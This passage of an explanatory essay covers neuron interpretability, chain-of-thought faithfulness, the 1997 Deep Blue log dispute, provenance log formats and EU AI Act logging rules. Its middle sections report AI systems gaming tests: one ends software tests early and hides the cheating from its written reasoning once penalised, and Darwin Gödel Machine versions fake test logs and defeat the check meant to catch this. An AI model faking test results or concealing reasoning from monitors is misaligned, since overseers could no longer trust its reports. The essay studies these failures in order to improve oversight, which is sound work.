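A neuron is one of the network's basic units, and its activation is a single number. If each neuron had one clear meaning, the activations from a forward pass would be close to a labelled record, and researchers wouldn't have to guess which concepts to probe for. Most researchers came to believe that it was hopeless to look for one clear meaning in each neuron. A well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which suggested that networks use the same neuron for unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

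Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that researchers had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape shared by both. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons in an older model interpretable.

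Cammarata warns that the 90% figure depends on how broadly one defines a job and how many weak activations one counts. *Media Monitor* also reports criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. The 90% and 0.01% figures don't directly conflict, since someone can know what most parts of a machine respond to without knowing how they work together.

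Two papers from November 2026 tested neurons more systematically. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. A second model, given only a description, could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test is fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. Predicting the activation word by word is harder, and substituting those predictions for the neuron's real activations made up for 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off.

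In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron promotes the word "John" both in questions about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in questions about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John, so a reader who relied on that description would miss what the neuron does.

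The number of neurons is a harder problem than their individual meanings. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 for each token (a word or part of a word) in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. That is too many descriptions for a person to read to understand one token, so explanations based on neurons have the same problem as large search trees.

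Explaining one choice may take far fewer neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations built from neurons can be as small as those built from sparse autoencoder features, and they built software that traces which neurons contributed to an output. But Shone and Dunlap report that researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, so even a correct description of one neuron seldom explains an answer.

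Neurons have already proved useful in a narrower task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals, and the differences helped an auditor find behaviours that the retraining had hidden. This recent work is on image and language models, so it is not yet known whether a chess network's prior of 0.8 can be broken down as neatly into contributions from neurons.

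### Written reasoning

The chain of thought that many language models write before they answer is a third kind of record, which the network produces about its own work and any reader can use. It can also affect the answer, because the model's earlier text is part of its input as it continues. But each word comes from another forward pass, and the text need not include everything that influenced the result.

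Researchers can test for omissions in a model's written reasoning by changing the question. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes adding a hint about the answer to questions and looking for cases in which the model changed its answer to match. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in only a quarter of those cases on average.

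*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) tested models on ordinary questions without hints, asking separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a sensible-looking argument each time. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% for one model, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

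Claude's rates of about 75% on the hint test and 0.04% on the paired questions are compatible because the tests measure different things. The hint test measures how often the reasoning leaves out a known influence, counting only answers which that influence had changed. The paired questions detect only influences strong enough to produce a visible contradiction, so a rate of 0.04% doesn't mean that the reasoning was complete in the other 99.96% of cases.

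Incomplete reasoning can still be useful. Naru News describes OpenAI research from 2025 on an AI system that cheated by ending software tests early. A monitor given only the system's actions caught 60% of the cheating, and one also given its reasoning caught 95%. When researchers penalised another system for mentioning cheating in its reasoning, it still cheated, though less often, and no longer mentioned it.

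These measurements come from older models, and newer ones may reveal less. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better basic training improves the first ability, and reinforcement learning can increase the second. OpenAI calls both imperfect indicators, but expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models improve. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and gives this as one reason for inspecting activations directly.

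### Comparing the three sources

None of these studies compared a search record, an analysis of the network and written reasoning on the same decision, so the table draws on what each of the three has provided in the systems where researchers have tried it.

| | Search record | Probing and intervention | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which alternatives did the system consider? | Best source: the options it examined, and how much it examined each | A few lines of play, in positions where researchers already know what to look for | The options that the model mentions |
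| What outcome did it expect? | A value estimate and a likely continuation for each well-searched option | The network's own value estimate, and sometimes its next few moves | A prediction in words, if the model writes one |
| What feature of the situation drove the judgement? | The decisive leaf, but not the reason for its score | Best source, for features that researchers can define and change | A stated reason, which may omit the real one |
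| Expert labour | Moderate: knowledge of the domain, and time to find the right branch | High: specialists have to design probes, interventions and controls | Low to read, but higher to verify |

In the invented position from earlier, the network gives a rook move a prior of 0.8 and a knight sacrifice a prior of 0.01. If the program plays the rook move after 1,000 simulations, the search record shows the predicted continuation and that the program never tried the sacrifice. An interpretability researcher could test whether the sacrifice ranked above the rook move at an intermediate layer, and whether steering the network away from safe play would raise the sacrifice's prior. The results might explain the low prior, but finding out whether the sacrifice works would take a new search.

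A language model playing the same position might write that the sacrifice exposes its king. This answer is the quickest to read, and it identifies a feature without anyone having to guess what to probe for. Someone who doubts it could move the king to a safer square, ask again and see whether the choice changes. Like the hint experiment, this test requires no access to the network's activations, but it is rough because moving the king changes other things about the position.

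Studying networks like Leela's takes little computing time compared with the specialist time it needs. Cruz ran every experiment on one consumer graphics card in two days. Jenner and colleagues inspected the network's attention patterns by hand to identify 78 components that follow the moves of knights, bishops and rooks, and still could not describe exactly how the look-ahead works. By comparison, the five experts who read the Tug of War agent's trees found several impossible predictions in about four hours, mostly by knowing the rules of the game. AI agents like those of Tigges and colleagues, which write and test neuron descriptions, may reduce the labour of reading networks, but someone still has to establish which neurons mattered to a particular decision.

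## Whether the record can be relied on as evidence

A search record is evidence of how a system decided only if somebody produces it and there is some reason to believe that it is complete and unaltered. Every use described so far assumes that these conditions are met, but an investigator can't. A 1997 dispute over a chess computer raised all of these problems.

### Kasparov's request for Deep Blue's logs

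In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match. The controversy was about game 2, which Deep Blue won. According to a chess column in The Independent, everyone expected the machine to play its queen to b6 at move 36, threatening to win material but giving Kasparov a chance to counterattack. Instead it exchanged a pair of pawns (36.axb5) and then moved its bishop to e4 (37.Be4), which kept Kasparov's pieces shut in. Later in the game, Deep Blue overlooked a way for Kasparov to force a draw by endless checks. Kasparov overlooked it too, and resigned.

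*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that Kasparov argued that only the best players in the world could find 37.Be4, and that a machine able to find it should not have missed an easy draw. He even suggested that people might have been making moves for Deep Blue.

The obvious evidence was the machine's log of how it had evaluated its moves. *Technology Tangled Up in Blue* (Noden, 1997) reports that Kasparov said his biggest mistake was accepting IBM's conditions for the match, which denied him the log. According to *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer* (Chandrasekaran, 1997), IBM agreed on Saturday 10 May, after game 5, to leave a copy of the logs with a neutral party. On Sunday, after losing the match, Kasparov asked again for a printout, especially of game 2. IBM refused to release the logs to him or the public. The head of its team said that scientific journals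 might eventually publish parts of them, and denied that the computer had received any human help during the games.

IBM had a plausible reason to keep the logs secret during the match, since they would help an opponent prepare. Outlook India's *The Man Who Beat Kasparov* reports that Kasparov's conditions for another match included seeing the log of ten Deep Blue games in advance, to prepare as he would for a human opponent, whose past games he could study. But checking the charge of human help required only the log of one finished game. Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997* records that IBM declined a rematch and retired the machine.

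### What the logs show about the disputed moves

IBM published the logs on its website about three years after it dismantled Deep Blue, according to a computer-chess forum post, *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5* (Mader, 2006). Mader reads the logs as showing that the machine spent almost seven minutes on 36.axb5.

Schaeffer and Plaat had already offered an explanation in 1997. Deep Blue, they wrote, spent about 15 minutes on 37.Be4, when it normally took three minutes a move. It had first preferred Qb6, but that move "failed low", meaning that further search showed it was worth less than the program had assumed. Qb6 won material but gave Kasparov good play in return, whereas Be4 kept the gain without giving him that play. All of this was within Deep Blue's search depth, but the drawing line at the end of the game was slightly beyond it. On this account, the same program could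 easily have found the brilliant move and missed the draw.

The two accounts differ on both the move and the time. Deep Blue could have played Qb6 at move 36 or at move 37, so the accounts may describe separate decisions, or the 1997 article may have combined two decisions into one. Either way, a long search and a late change of move are what one would expect from a program that found a problem with its first choice.

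Mader was still suspicious and tried to reproduce the decision. At an average of 130 million positions a second, Deep Blue would have examined about 55 billion positions in seven minutes. Mader had two chess programs from 2006 examine more positions than that, which took them a day or two.

| Program | Positions examined | Preferred move | Rank of 36.axb5 | Highest estimate for Qb6, in pawns | Final estimate for Qb6, in pawns |
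|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fritz 9 | About 75 billion | 36.Qb6 | Fourth | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| Deep Shredder 9 | About 66 billion | 36.Qb6 | Second | 1.39 | 0.52 |

Newer programs doing the same amount of work did not choose Deep Blue's move, which Mader found odd. But programs with different evaluation formulas often choose different moves. The last two columns also favour IBM's account, because both programs rated Qb6 much lower as they searched deeper, and Schaeffer and Plaat say Deep Blue did the same.

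The logs are therefore consistent with IBM's denial, and none of these sources offers positive evidence of human help. But the logs couldn't settle the matter for someone who distrusted IBM, because IBM had kept them for years before publishing them, and by then nobody could run the position again on the original machine. If the neutral party had received the logs in May 1997, comparing them with the published version could have ruled out changes made after the handover, but not before it.

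The logs were also far from complete. IBM put Deep Blue's speed at about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in a three-minute move, so a log could only summarise the search. In the forum post *My observations on Kasparov vs Deep Blue rematch*, sje is sure that nobody cheated but thinks IBM should have programmed the machine to produce properly designed log files.

### A system that falsified its own test results

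Kasparov suspected people of interfering with a machine. A system that writes and runs code can also produce a false record without anyone's help.

This happened with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own program. Sakana AI built it in 2025 with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. The system tests each new version of the agent on programming tasks and keeps an archive of versions, any of which can become the parent of another. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent went from solving 20% of the real software problems on one benchmark to solving 50%.

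Some versions faked their test logs, so that code appeared to have passed tests that had never run. The agent takes its earlier logs as input, so it then carried on as if its changes had passed. The researchers next asked the system to fix this fault and scored each version on how well it did. Many versions made real improvements. Others defeated the check meant to detect the fault, and one of them got a perfect score. Sakana AI says it caught this because the archive keeps every code change and records which version each came from.

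The researchers had two records of the same events. The agent wrote the test log, which was false and would have been just as false if it had been saved in the archive. The software around the agent saved the code of each version, regardless of what the agent reported about it, and anyone could compare that code with the code of its parent version.

Many program archives combine material from outside the language model, namely the evaluator's scores, the time stamps and the saved code, with explanations the model generated of why it made an edit and what it tested. An investigator should treat those explanations as claims to check, for example by rerunning the tests on the saved version.

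A record that the system can't alter is useful as evidence only if someone reads it. Sakana AI's researchers reviewed the changes and say that this particular case was easy to detect. If the agent had been able to edit the archive, they would have had less reason to trust what they found.

### Tracing unsafe code when nobody saved the links

The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records which version came from which. But when several agents copy code from one another, each may have a full history of its own program and no record of where a borrowed function came from.

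In *Origin Attribution for Unsafe Behavior in Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Yu and Cui (October 2026) tested whether an investigator can trace an unsafe change to its origin without a record of which agents copied from which. They ran groups of three to seven coding agents that revised a program for routing requests and sometimes adopted functions from each other. At a known point, Yu and Cui introduced a change that let one kind of request skip the usual confirmation. The investigator had to name the agent and version that introduced the change, or say that it arose in the audited agent itself. Yu and Cui kept a record of the copying but used it only to mark the answers.

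Similar code is a poor guide, because agents rewrite what they copy. So is the date, because an unrelated agent may have made the same mistake earlier. And the agent that passed the code on may have got it from somewhere else. The method deals with these problems in five steps:

1. Find the first unsafe version of the audited agent's program.
2. Shortlist the three other agents whose versions of the function in question look most similar.
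3. Take up to two versions from each: its first unsafe version and its most similar one.
4. Put each candidate's function into the audited program, then run 16 ordinary inputs, seven malformed ones and the safety test. Keep the candidate only if the program behaves exactly as before.
5. Choose the earliest remaining candidate, go to that agent's first unsafe version, and repeat the search from there. If the first round leaves no candidate, conclude that the behaviour arose in the audited agent.

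Suppose agent B copies an unsafe function from A, changes some of the function's routine behaviour and passes it to C. C's function behaves like B's later version but no longer like A's, so the fourth step leads from C to B. Stopping there would put the blame on B. B's first unsafe version still behaves like A's, so repeating the search leads from B to A.

Yu and Cui compared this with a simpler method that tests every saved version of every other agent but doesn't repeat the search.

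| How the unsafe code reached the audited agent | Cases | Correct without repetition | Correct with the full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the source | 54 | 51 | 51 |
| Along a chain of agents | 33 | 22 | 32 |
| Through a branching tree of agents | 48 | 26 | 47 |
| It arose in the audited agent | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Total | 158 | 122 (77.2%) | 153 (96.8%) |

Yu and Cui had refined the method on these histories, so the 34 new cases they generated afterwards are a fairer test. The full method got all 34 right, and the simpler one got 22. On 11 cases with two other kinds of fault, the full method got 9 right and the simpler one got 7. Both of the full method's errors on those 11 cases occurred because an agent in the middle of the chain had revised the function so that it behaved like an unrelated, earlier instance of the fault. Two programs can behave alike without having a common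 origin, and testing can't show which of them an agent copied.

The most worrying result comes from an experiment in which Yu and Cui deleted the true source's archive in the 135 cases with an outside source. The method then identified the wrong agent as the source in 128 cases and wrongly found no outside source in the other seven. Nothing in the output indicated that an archive was missing. An investigator who relies on such a method therefore needs an independent list of the agents that existed, as well as the surviving histories.

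The method takes about half a second per case, but it needs a known unsafe behaviour, a test for it and the name of the function responsible. If the software had saved the source version when it made the copy, an investigator could look up the answer.

### A common log format

*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a format for saving such links as a system runs. The format is intended for AI agents that do scientific research and is also designed to cover tree search and evolutionary populations. Existing tools can log every call to a language model, but one laboratory may store a program's parent in a database, another in a file name and a third in the message attached to an edit, so nobody can run the same query on all three logs.

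The proposed format has a few record types, each with a fixed meaning. The table applies the main ones to the two kinds of search record.

| Record type | In a tree search | In a program archive |
|---|---|---|
| Individual: one version of anything worth inspecting | A situation, plan or partial solution | A program |
| Operator: an event that derives one individual from others | The expansion of a node | An edit, or a combination of two programs |
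| Fitness record: one evaluator's result for one individual | A value estimate | A test score |
| Archive event: the addition or removal of an individual | A branch that the search keeps or drops | A program that enters or leaves the archive |
| Steering command: an intervention from outside | A person changes the goal | A person gives the system a hint |

Each operator lists its parents and children, so together they show the lineage. Other records identify the run and the agent, instrument or person responsible for each event.

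The log is append-only, so software can add events but never change or remove old ones, and a correction is added as a new event. Each score must include the evaluator's name and version, and a later evaluator can add a different score without overwriting it. Under these rules, the Red Queen Gödel Machine would have to keep its old scores, so a reader could still find the one that led it to choose program 12 as a parent. The log would also have an event for each rejected program, and a mathematician's hint to AlphaEvolve would appear as a steering command just before the improvement it caused.

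Some logs contain private or commercially sensitive data. Yin and colleagues would let the owner hide an event's content but not the fact that it took place, so that a reader can tell private evidence from missing evidence.

They suggest using signatures and hash chains to make tampering visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. In a hash chain, each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, so an edited entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. The owner of the log could still edit an entry and recalculate the rest of the chain. Other people could detect this only if the owner had given one of them the latest fingerprint when the log was made. IBM could have shared a fingerprint in 1997 without revealing anything about how Deep Blue evaluated positions.

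Yin and colleagues say that their format doesn't prevent fabrication, and that a log can accurately record a bad criterion. If the Darwin Gödel Machine's false test results had gone into such a log, the hash chain would have protected them from later changes like any other entry. The requirement to name the evaluator would help, because a reader could then see that no independent program had produced the results.

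The format is still a proposal. Yin and colleagues suggest trials, such as giving reviewers AI-written papers with and without these logs and timing how long they take to find unsupported claims, but report no results. The format also suits slow searches better than fast ones. An evolutionary run with a hundred rounds is easy to log event by event, but a program like AlphaZero examines far too many positions for that, and the format has no dedicated record type for priors or visit counts. For such programs, a developer could save the finished tree as one file at the moment of decision and log the file's fingerprint, so that nobody could pass off a later targeted expansion as part of the original search.

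### Logging and explanation duties in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has separate requirements for keeping an audit trail and for explaining decisions. Both apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for dispatching emergency services and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not chess programs.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. The supplier and the organisation that uses the system must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

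Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If they ask, the organisation must give them a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

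The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these rules. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the chapter on high-risk systems, including the logging duties. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as emergency dispatch and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Article 86 is in a different chapter and appears to keep its original date. But it depends on the postponed chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so people may not be able to rely on the article before December 2027.

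Suppose an ambulance service uses MCTS to choose which vehicle to send, and saves every search tree. The trees alone would probably not satisfy Article 12. They show what the planner examined, but not necessarily when it ran, which version was running, what data it received, whether it failed, or whether a dispatcher overrode it, so the service would need to log that information too. But Article 12 doesn't require saving every branch of a search, so a system could comply without recording the alternatives it considered. The article also doesn't mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering.

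A raw tree would be even less useful as an explanation. The EU Court of Justice considered a similar question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment had worked.

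The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. A search tree describes every step in detail, so handing one over would fail this test. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the Court requires soundness but doesn't want completeness at the cost of clarity.

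The Court suggested it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to a contrastive explanation. The ambulance service might tell a patient that the nearest vehicle would have come if it had carried a ventilator. To be sure of this, the service would need the search record or would have to rerun the planner with that one fact changed.

The ruling interprets a data protection right that covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Article 86 also covers decisions in which the system only advises a person. It requires a "clear and meaningful" explanation, so a court is unlikely to accept a raw search tree there either.

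The Court also ruled that when a company says an explanation would reveal its trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. A similar arrangement in 1997 would have let a neutral expert check the log of game 2 without showing Kasparov how Deep Blue evaluated its positions.
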